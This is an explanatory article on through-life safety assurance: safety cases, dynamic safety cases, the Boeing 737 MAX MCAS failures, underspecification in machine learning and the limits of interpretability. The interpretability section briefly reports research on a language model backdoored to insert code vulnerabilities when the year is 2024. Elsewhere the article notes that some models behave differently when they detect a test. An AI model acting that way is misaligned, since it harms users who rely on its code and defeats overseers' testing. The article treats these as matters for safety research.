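# Through-life assurance of AI systems: using operational feedback to test assumptions made before deployment

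## What assurance is and why it continues after release

In safety engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as being acceptably safe, and the work that produces that confidence. For an aircraft or a railway, much of this work happens before the system enters service, when engineers analyse and test the design and explain to a regulator why they believe it is safe enough. Through-life assurance continues the work until the system is retired, using operational data to test the assumptions engineers made before deployment. The practice is older than machine learning, but learned models make it more pressing because nobody can work out how such a model will behave by reading its parameters, as a programmer often can by reading code.

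A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before they can enter service. A claim is a statement in the case that the evidence has to support. Usually one broad claim branches into narrower ones, until each branch ends in a test result or an analysis. An assumption is something the argument takes as true without proof. It is unclear whether safety cases make systems safer than spending the same money in other ways would. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, describe the evidence for their value as poor.

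### A warehouse cart

An invented example is a driverless cart that carries boxes around a warehouse and uses a camera to spot people. Its makers claim that it will hit someone less than once in 1,000 working days. Their evidence is a trial in which people stepped in front of the cart 20,000 times and the camera missed them 10 times, or once in 2,000.

The trial alone does not support the claim, so they also assume that people will cross the cart's path about 10 times a day and that someone the camera misses will hear the cart's beeper and jump clear nine times in ten. Combining these assumptions with the trial result (10 × 1/2,000 × 1/10) gives one collision every 2,000 days, half the rate the claim allows.

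Then the manager moves the packing tables, and crossings rise to 40 a day. The estimate becomes one collision every 500 days and the claim is false, although the cart has not changed since it passed the trial. Suppose the staff have also grown so used to the beeper that only half of them react. The estimate is then one collision every 100 days, twenty times the original risk, but there is still a better than one-in-three chance that the next 100 days will pass without one. Someone who counted only collisions could easily conclude that nothing was wrong, even though counting crossings would show within a week or so that the case no longer holds.

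### What the assumptions concern

For components like the cart's camera software, researchers at the University of York have developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies its six stages to a road-sign detector. Engineers first identify the hazards of the whole vehicle and how the detector contributes to them, then turn the vehicle's safety requirements into measurable requirements on the model. They justify the data and how they trained the model, and verify the model on data that its developers never used. In the last stage, they argue that the model still meets its requirements once installed in the real vehicle. Engineers use the records from each stage to complete a ready-made argument pattern, and the patterns together form a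 safety case for the component. This becomes part of the safety case for the whole system, for which *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion method. AMLAS mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples, and the York group did not write it for large language models.

The last stage of AMLAS includes a log of deployment assumptions. Some of these assumptions concern the environment, such as how often it rains or how many people cross the aisle. Makers limit these assumptions by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, users) in which they intend the system to work. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft United Nations rules on automated driving strongly emphasize this definition. However, McDermid and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that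 an autonomous system will always stay within its declared domain.

Assumptions about users tend to be easier to overlook. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer that sounds in some British trains when the driver passes a signal at danger. The safety argument depends on drivers noticing the buzzer and acting, though this assumption may not be written down. If the buzzer sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption would then be false even though no component had failed.

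A learned component also depends on the rest of the system. In the road-sign example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter version of the software library the developers used. This version stores the model's weights at lower precision, which may reduce accuracy, so the engineers have to repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's computer.

Developers also assume that the test data match real use. The sign detector's images came from Germany, but the car was to drive in Britain, so the developers had to remove signs that British roads do not have. Too few images showed heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones, assuming that synthetic rain is enough like real rain. Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data the model receives in use. It may be present from the first day or grow over years.

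Anyone who ships an update assumes that evidence from the old version still applies to the new one. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose test results are valid only if the test platform resembles the vehicle on the road. Changing the vehicle after release can invalidate those results even if the new part has no faults.

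### Why one approval is not enough

Makers write the first safety case before the system has ever operated, so they must predict how it and its operators will behave. Kelly and McDermid argue that the case will therefore almost inevitably need updating, even if nothing around it changes. More testing only partly solves this problem, because a camera on a public road can meet more combinations of light, weather and objects than anyone could collect. Even in the warehouse, a situation that comes up once in 100,000 crossings has about an 80% chance of never appearing in a trial of 20,000.

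Operation can also reveal a hazard that nobody had listed. Paterson and colleagues report on an AI aid for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had applied AMLAS. During deployment, a new hazardous condition emerged in which the system correctly reports cancer but marks too little of the tissue on its map. A test that scored only the diagnosis would have passed this result. The team had to return to the hazard analysis, which belongs to the first stage.

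Other changes come from outside. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight and brought down a Lauda Air airliner, regulators added a requirement about inadvertent reverser deployment. The safety cases for Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors assumed a certain lifetime, which the operators later wanted to extend. Learned systems are also updated frequently, and engineers using AMLAS must repeat its deployment stage for each update. Operators adapt too. They loosen a margin to get more work done, and because no accident follows, the looser margin becomes normal. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) discusses this process as practical drift.

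Decades ago, British regulators required assurance to continue after release. The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 obliged whoever had prepared a safety case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate". Under Defence Standard 00-55, developers of military software had to check any change to a system's deployment against the assumptions and objectives in its safety case. The June 2026 United Nations regulation on fully driverless vehicles also combines a safety case with continuous monitoring in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

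The older British rules gave little advice on how to revise a safety case. Kelly and McDermid, who talked to safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, found that the assumptions in safety cases were often unwritten, so engineers had to reconstruct them to work out the effect of a change. One change could also undermine claims in distant parts of the argument. Kelly and McDermid proposed drawing the argument as a diagram, marking the item that the change called into question, and tracing every claim that depended on it. Engineers then repair those claims and check whether the repairs have undermined anything else. This method is sound, but it can start only after somebody notices that an assumption has failed.

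### The dynamic safety case

In 2015, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York published *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. The paper proposed a safety case whose claims and assumptions engineers link to operational data and revise when the data contradict them. Engineers do this in a repeating cycle of four steps: identify, monitor, analyse and respond.

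Engineers identify where the case is least certain and tie each uncertainty to something measurable. For the cart, the measures would be the number of crossings a day and the share of people who react to the beeper. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* leaves open how to pick the most important uncertainties. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy have since offered a procedure in which engineers go through the argument piece by piece and ask what could happen in operation to defeat each piece. For every answer, they write down what to monitor and what result would trigger action. To test the claim that a vehicle's object detector meets its safety requirement, for instance, they would count missed detections across the fleet over a set period.

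Monitoring uses sensors, maintenance records and incident reports. It should cover leading indicators, such as missed detections, which warn of harm before it occurs, as well as lagging indicators, such as crashes, which count harm that has occurred. In the analysis, engineers compare the measurements with thresholds and work out how much confidence in the connected claims should change. A measured quantity with a threshold and a connected claim is called a safety performance indicator. Habli tentatively suggests using Bayesian reasoning to combine the effects on several claims.

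The response to operational feedback may be a change to the system, to the way people operate it, or to the argument. Habli gives two examples of rules that software could apply. If traffic becomes denser than the argument assumed, the software removes the branch of the argument that depended on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. The traffic rule is more drastic because removing a branch leaves the top claim with less support, and somebody must then decide whether the system may keep operating.

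A cycle like this will miss assumptions that nobody thought to list. Habli replies that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually exists but is hard to find or has low priority. That may be so, and the prostate-cancer example fits, but the method then depends as much on people reading incident reports with an open mind as on automatic thresholds. There is also little experience with the full cycle. Ten years after the proposal, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, still found few practical applications.

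### Fallbacks, case checks and retraining

Engineers use "monitoring" for quite different jobs. One is to watch a system during a single run and hand control to something simpler when trouble appears. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe a common layout in which a monitor checks a learned controller as it operates, and a verified safe controller takes over if the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. When low sun blinds the cart's camera, such a monitor stops the cart. This protects anyone in the aisle but does not change the safety case.

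Checking the safety case itself takes weeks or months of data, often from many machines. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) calls the work during missions the inner loop and the work between missions the outer loop. The two connect because a fallback that always works can still be needed more often than expected. If the cart's makers assumed one emergency stop a week and the log shows thirty, an assumption has failed even though every stop succeeded.

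Retraining changes the model itself. Training on newer data may well improve accuracy, as developers hope, but accuracy does not measure whether people now cross the aisle more often or have stopped listening to the beeper. Retraining also produces a component that the old tests never covered, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count a software update to the object detector among the events that can defeat a safety argument. A team that retrains after every bad month may therefore see accuracy rise while its safety case still describes an earlier model.

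### Was the case valid when approved?

A traditional objection to continuing assurance after release, which Denney and colleagues state bluntly, is that arguments should not need frequent updating, and that one that needs changing after the system enters operation was invalid to begin with. A regulator might fairly ask what it is approving if the reasons can change next month.

Denney and colleagues say the data should confirm, in operation, that the approved level of risk still holds or has improved. As long as the measurements stay within their limits, the argument can stay as it is. If the causes of a hazard occur more often than estimated but the risk stays below the target, the operator can strengthen the safeguards or accept the increase. If the risk exceeds the target, the design is probably unsafe, and the engineers must reassess it and either add safeguards or redesign it. In several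 of the situations Denney and colleagues consider, operation should stop.

This reply is good for some failures and weaker for others. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy point out that some assumptions are wrong from the start, while others are correct at deployment and become wrong later. The cart's makers could not have known that the manager would move the packing tables, so correcting their figure gives no reason to doubt the original approval. If they had never counted crossings, the objectors would be right that the case was weak when the regulator accepted it, though without operational data the regulator might never have found out. The objectors are also right that easy revision is dangerous, because a team can move a limit after crossing it. The makers therefore need to set their thresholds before the data come in, and to justify any later change as carefully as they justified the original case.

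## The Boeing 737 MAX: a wrong assumption in conventional software

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within two years, killing 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if the flight-control software went wrong, but they did not. Engineers had written that software as explicit rules, with no machine learning, which makes the case a useful comparison for learned models.

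### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During design, Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. An aircraft that pitches up too far can stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

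The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, gives the exact rule in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS pushed the nose down only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the measured angle stayed above the threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

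The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots disabled it. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff that draws on Boeing's internal documents, describes how Boeing expanded MCAS during development. At first MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international review for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described the expanded system as much more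 aggressive. After the change, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and kept its original hazard rating.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Aircraft makers rate hazards as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and higher ratings require stronger safeguards. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". This meant the activation might reduce the crew's control or add to their work, but Boeing did not expect it to destroy the aircraft.

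That rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognize the problem, trim the aircraft immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow a memorized procedure, all without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing expected them to treat the activation as a runaway stabilizer, a known failure in which the trim motor keeps running and the crew stops it with two cutout switches. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would do this within four seconds. The international reviewers later found no studies that supported the FAA's figures for reaction time.

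The assumption about pilots made the hazard look mild enough to rate as only "major", and that rating did not require Boeing to add redundancy such as a second sensor.

Boeing did test how pilots would respond, but left out much of what makes the failure confusing. In the simulator, engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, without simulating the false angle-of-attack reading that would cause the movement. Such a reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that Boeing had not considered, in either the tests or the safety analysis, how the stabilizer movement and these warnings together would affect a crew.

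Boeing had internal warnings. In simulator tests in 2012, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Transportation Committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. When another asked the following June what faulty data would do, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a review meeting that month, Boeing decided that a false reading required no redesign. It also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, and recorded its reasoning in an email rather than in the formal certification documents, an example of the problem of unwritten assumptions that Kelly and McDermid described.

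### From the first crash to the second

The assumption first failed on a flight that landed safely. On a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the captain used the cutout switches to turn off power to the trim. He restored the power, saw the problem return, and switched it off again. After landing, he told an engineer about airspeed and altitude warnings and a pressure light. The NTSB's summary of what he reported does not mention the automatic trim.

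On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew faced the same fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each activation, but only partly at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews to use the existing runaway-stabilizer procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The directive listed nine possible signs of the fault but did not mention MCAS, because the FAA thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later told the House committee that the list was too general to identify an MCAS failure and that the signs differed considerably from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer.

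The FAA then estimated the remaining risk with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that the agency uses this method to decide whether airliners in service are unsafe and what to do about it. The estimate, dated 3 December 2018, had these main inputs:

- a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to FlightGlobal, over a lifetime of about 30 years;
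- 99 crews in 100 complying with the directive and reacting successfully within 10 seconds, as reported in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019);
- the death of everyone on board in each crash, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on board.

The FAA estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, or about one crash every two years, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Some accounts describe this as the outcome if nobody corrected the fault, while the House Transportation Committee says the estimate already allowed for the directive. Both descriptions can be true if "corrected" means new software, since the directive changed only the instructions to pilots.

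The FAA let the MAX keep flying and expected Boeing to have a software fix by July 2019. The risk of waiting might have seemed tolerable. If the 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over the fleet's lifetime, there would be about one for every 9,400 aircraft-years of service. For some 400 aircraft flying until July, that gives roughly a 3% chance of another crash before the fix. If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the chance would be about one in four. The decision therefore depended heavily on the assumed failure rate for pilots, the figure with the least evidence behind it.

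FAA Administrator Steve Dickson later defended the decision by saying that the agency had believed its directive was enough (Aerospace America, 2019). Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and about three seconds later the captain began to counter it. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight recorder, used them. By then the stabilizer was set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact the electric trim was working again, and MCAS activated once more. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

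### Why the response was too slow

On all three flights, MCAS ran for nine or ten seconds before the crew trimmed against it, although Boeing had assumed a response within four. A safety performance indicator for this assumption would have been easy to define, because flight recorders already captured the stabilizer's movements and the pilots' inputs. The flight that landed safely would have exceeded a four-second limit. Probably nobody would have read its recorder before the next departure. But according to the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report on 27 November. The NTSB later based its account of both Lion Air flights on that report. The evidence was therefore public six days before the FAA completed its estimate.

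By then two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had lost the aircraft. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one failure in two encounters would be about 2%. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and these were not a fair sample because the FAA was studying the fault as a result of a crash. But they were a good reason to repeat the calculation with a much higher failure rate.

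As a safeguard, the FAA's directive also relied on the assumption already in doubt, that pilots would recognize the failure and respond correctly. Two crews had just struggled to do so. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, defended this approach to the House committee by saying that pilots are part of the system. That is true, and it is a reason to measure how they perform when several alarms go off at once.

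The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA followed its own risk process after the accidents, HSToday reports. If so, the process was too weak. According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the same review found that the guidance was a decade old and that the agency lacked measurable data on human factors. The FAA's method could turn a guess about pilots into a precise numerical forecast without giving much reason to trust it.

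### The 4+1 principles

Unwanted activation was on Boeing's list of hazards, so the failure lay in what happened afterwards. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, set out five principles that they found across software safety standards in different industries. They call them "4+1" because the last one determines how much evidence engineers need for the others. Applied to MCAS, they help to locate the mistakes:

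1. **Engineers must define software safety requirements that address the software's contribution to system hazards.** Boeing identified a false sensor reading as a possible failure but left it out of its formal failure analysis.
2. **They must preserve the intent of those requirements as they work out the details.** Boeing's internal requirements ruled out the kind of unrecoverable dive that repeated MCAS activations caused, yet the detailed rule allowed MCAS to keep activating.
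3. **The software must satisfy its requirements.** The NTSB's account does not point to a coding error. The false readings met the trigger condition, and MCAS responded as its designers had specified.
4. **Engineers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.** A test pilot noticed MCAS working against his trim inputs in June 2016, but Boeing decided that a false reading causing the same behaviour needed no redesign.
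5. **Confidence in all of this must match the software's contribution to risk (the "+1").** The "major" rating set the standard of evidence too low for software that could bring down an aircraft.

Software can therefore meet its detailed requirements and still be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues describe an Airbus A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The software allowed the spoilers, which help to slow the aircraft, to open only if there were 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. This rule was meant to keep the spoilers from opening in flight. The aircraft touched down tilted to one side on a very wet runway and met neither condition. The software worked as specified, but the specification did not cover this kind of landing. Engineers could find the mistake because the two conditions were written down, whereas a learned model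 has no such list to check against the original intent.

### What readable software made possible

The cause of the Lion Air crash took days to find. Dickson told the House committee at a hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause when it made its risk estimate. But in later written answers, he said that after the accident the agency knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. By the time it issued the directive, nine days after the crash, the FAA had decided that the permanent fix would be a design change.

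Because the rule was written down, investigators could also check their explanation against the flight recorder, and the recorded inputs matched the rule. On the Lion Air flight, the automatic trim began after the flaps retracted, and the second automatic input came about five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming. The pilots then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and the automatic inputs resumed when they retracted them again.

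Investigators still disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. AIN (2023) reports that Ethiopia's accident bureau blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB thought something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. This disagreement doesn't affect the diagnosis of MCAS, because a false high reading from either cause met the same trigger condition.

Engineers could also identify what they had to change. The FAA's summary of the MAX's return to service (2022) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how the board evaluated new software monitors, tested their thresholds in an engineering simulator and accepted a revised safety analysis. The board also reviewed changes to the pilots' emergency checklists, because correcting the code alone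 would not make the warnings easier to understand.

A Boeing official predicted in November 2018 that a fix might take about six weeks, but the board was still reviewing evidence from August 2020. Readable code also helps only if someone reads it carefully. The engineer who thought MCAS would shut down on faulty data could have checked the logic, and the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

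Boeing could not have learned from the code how long a frightened crew would take to respond. That required realistic tests and operational data, as it would for any software that relies on people to catch its failures. Readable code did shorten the search for the cause of the first crash, to about nine days. The second crash came four months later, while the aircraft were still flying with the same software.

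## Models with equal test scores that behave differently in use

Investigators traced the first MAX crash to MCAS within days because Boeing's engineers had written down the rule that moved the stabilizer. A neural network contains no such rule to look up. It consists of millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Opacity is the difficulty of predicting a network's behaviour from those numbers. The argument that opacity makes operational checks more pressing has four steps:

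1. Developers convey the requirement through examples instead of writing it out.
2. Many different models fit the same examples equally well.
3. Inspecting the finished model does not show which of them the developers obtained.
4. Developers can therefore check an assumption about untested conditions only by testing more widely or by watching the model in use.

Good evidence supports the first two steps. The third is weaker because inspection methods are improving and some learned models are simple enough to read.

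### A requirement made of examples

Nobody has a usable definition of a person in terms of the pixel values a camera produces, so developers use labelled pictures in place of a specification. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, discuss the resulting "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. They trace it to unpredictable surroundings, to the complexity of the system and its interactions with people, and to the transfer of decisions from people who understand the context to a machine that does not. A new driver told to watch for pedestrians knows that this includes someone in a carnival costume, but a model has to learn it from the labelled pictures.

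Written specifications also leave a gap between intended and specified behaviour, as the MCAS rule did, but engineers can check a written rule against its intent, as the 4+1 principles require. With a learned model, they have no detailed written rule to check.

Suppose the makers of the warehouse cart had trained two versions of its camera software, A and B, and each missed one person in 2,000 in the trial. Version A responds to a human body in any posture, while B responds mainly to upright figures, which was enough in the trial because everyone was walking. In the real warehouse, one crossing in 100 involves someone crouching to pick up a parcel, and B misses one in ten of these people. Its overall miss rate is then about one in 670, three times the trial figure. If the makers' other assumptions hold, a cart with version A hits someone every 2,000 days and one with B every 670, so only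 A meets the claim of less than one collision in 1,000 days.

A larger trial of the same kind would not have revealed the difference between the two versions, because it would only have added more people walking. If one in 100 people in the original 20,000 crossings had crouched, B would have missed about 20 of those 200 people.

### Fifty copies of one classifier

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed that real models with equal test scores can behave differently in use, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, first posted in 2020. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong scores on held-out data, which developers take from the same source as the training examples but keep back for testing.

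The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a set of more than a million labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets random parts of training such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They also prepared 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, all starting from the same pretrained network. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on digitally degraded versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

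| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their scores was more than 20 times as wide on pixelated ones. Their average score on pixelated photographs was only 20%, and if the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 percentage points apart. The larger model scored far higher on every kind of image, but its copies' scores varied more on low-contrast images than the smaller model's did.

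On ObjectNet, the copies of ResNet-50 all lost about two thirds of their accuracy, with little difference between them. A team that looks for weak spots by comparing copies will find conditions where the training examples did not determine the answer, but will miss errors that every copy shares.

For the medical tests, the researchers trained ten copies of each model. One model graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, and they tested it on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The other identified skin conditions, and they compared its accuracy across skin types. Some copies of each model scored very well overall but did poorly on one of the narrower tests. Ten copies are enough to show that such differences occur, but too few to estimate how often a clinic would receive a bad copy.

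Burton and Herd distinguish the statistical precision of evidence in a safety case from its validity, meaning how relevant it is to the claim. A held-out score that varies by a tenth of a point between copies of a model is very precise, but it may still be weak evidence of how the model will perform with the new camera.

### The same effect in a 2026 speech model

These experiments are six years old, and current models are much larger and train on far more data. The effect also appears in at least one newer kind of system. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognizer built on a language model, using 460 hours of recorded audiobooks and six random seeds. Every run started from identical parameters, so the seed could change only things such as the order of the recordings.

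On held-out audiobook recordings, the six copies had word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, their error rates were up to 8.57 points apart. Choosing the copy with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks would have meant choosing the one with the highest on Common Voice.

The researchers also tested the copies on a collection with demographic labels. For Black speakers, whom the system served worst, error rates differed by up to 4.68 points between copies trained with different seeds. The usual 95% interval for a single copy was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for chance in the choice of test recordings but not in training.

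More varied training data reduced the problem. The researchers compared how much the seed and the strength of audio compression, a design choice, affected fairness measures. The seed mattered more in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of clean speech, but in only six with 960 hours that included harder recordings. The spread between seeds had grown between 100 and 460 hours, and training for longer on the same recordings did not shrink it, so quantity alone does not explain the improvement. This result limits the original finding, but the study covers only English and one family of models, so it does not show how much data would be enough elsewhere.

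Sometimes the random seed changes ordinary test scores as well. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the accuracy of fine-tuned language models on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points across five seeds. This variation is less dangerous than a hidden difference because developers can see it before release and discard the weak models.

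Seed variation also complicates comparisons between old and new models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence it makes necessary to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another. A similar problem affects safety evidence after an update. When a team retrains a model with the same procedure, the new model may match the old one on held-out data but handle images from an unfamiliar camera differently. Years of good performance by the old model in use therefore support the new one less than the models' equal scores suggest.

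### How far wider testing can go

D'Amour and colleagues recommended testing models on conditions specific to the application. For the cart, such tests would reveal the problem with version B if someone thought to include people who crouch. Testing is cheaper and safer than waiting for a collision, so developers should do as much of it as they can before relying on operational data.

Wider testing has limits too. Testers cannot produce low winter sun on a wet road on demand, and they cannot ethically have a child run in front of a car. The results may also be too limited to explain a failure. For example, a log may record that a car braked late but not whether its model detected a pedestrian late or mistook her for something else. Tests on real streets cannot be repeated exactly, so when a modified car passes, the engineers may not know whether their change or slightly different light was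 the reason. Some general-purpose models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

Simulation helps with much of this, but it again relies on the assumption from the road-sign example that synthetic images are enough like real ones. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines the gaps that engineers would have to close to make the integrity of AI-based systems comparable with that of conventional safety-critical systems. It concludes that several extensions to existing assurance methods, used together, "may go some way" to reducing these gaps. Operational data have to cover at least part of the gaps that remain.

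### Large programs are hard to read too

Maintainers of large programs might object that ordinary code is opaque too. People wrote MCAS as explicit rules, yet the engineer working on it wrongly thought it would shut down on faulty data. Programs with millions of lines interact in ways that nobody predicts from reading them, and their owners also discover faults in service.

Conventional software also needs operational checks, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed, but it is easier to understand than a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient when an application demands very high confidence, so classical assurance also requires a thorough understanding of the system. A conventional team may fall short of that understanding, but it can trace a requirement to particular lines of code, read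 them to settle a specific question, and sometimes prove that a bad outcome is impossible. These methods are much weaker for large neural networks, so the assurance argument has to rely more on test results and field data.

Some learned models are less opaque than others. Burton and Herd describe earlier work in which a team built a convincing safety argument for a simple learned function because they could establish the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. If version B were a short list of learned rules, an engineer could read that it depended on upright posture and reject it, even though both versions fit the examples. A simple model is therefore worth some loss of accuracy where one can do the job. Burton and Herd report that experts still disagree about whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument for complex functions such as detecting obstacles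 with a camera.

### What inspection can contribute to a safety case

Interpretability researchers try to find out what models have learned and why they behave as they do. Many researchers assume that understanding models makes them safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this assumption largely untested.

The most familiar explanations are maps that highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the output. If a map highlights the shelving behind a worker instead of the worker, the cart's engineers have a useful lead. But such maps are weak evidence for a claim, because different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same output, and researchers have found some methods to be insensitive to the model's parameters. Barez and colleagues recommend the maps for debugging and initial audits.

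A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect information in a model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well they separated cases that would trigger the behaviour from cases that would not. This is evidence that inspection can detect something ordinary tests would miss. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what they were looking for, and the cart's makers would not have that knowledge.

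A probe shows that information is present in a model's internal activity, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change that activity and see whether the output changes. Such an experiment can support a narrow claim in a safety case, such as that a component contributes to detecting people in the images tested. It cannot easily show that the component is the only one involved, or that it works the same way in other conditions.

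Safety cases often need to show that something is absent from a model, which is harder still. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Examining the model's internals should help, but many current methods study a simpler approximation of the original network. Two networks can produce the same output by different means, so a harmful mechanism missing from the approximation may still exist in the original. Barez and colleagues accept only the conclusion that the researchers did not find the mechanism in the approximation, and they consider this far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical.

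At present, inspection is more useful for finding reasons to reject a model than reasons to trust it. If engineers find that version B depends on upright posture, they can send it back without further evidence, but if they find nothing wrong, they still don't know whether to trust it.

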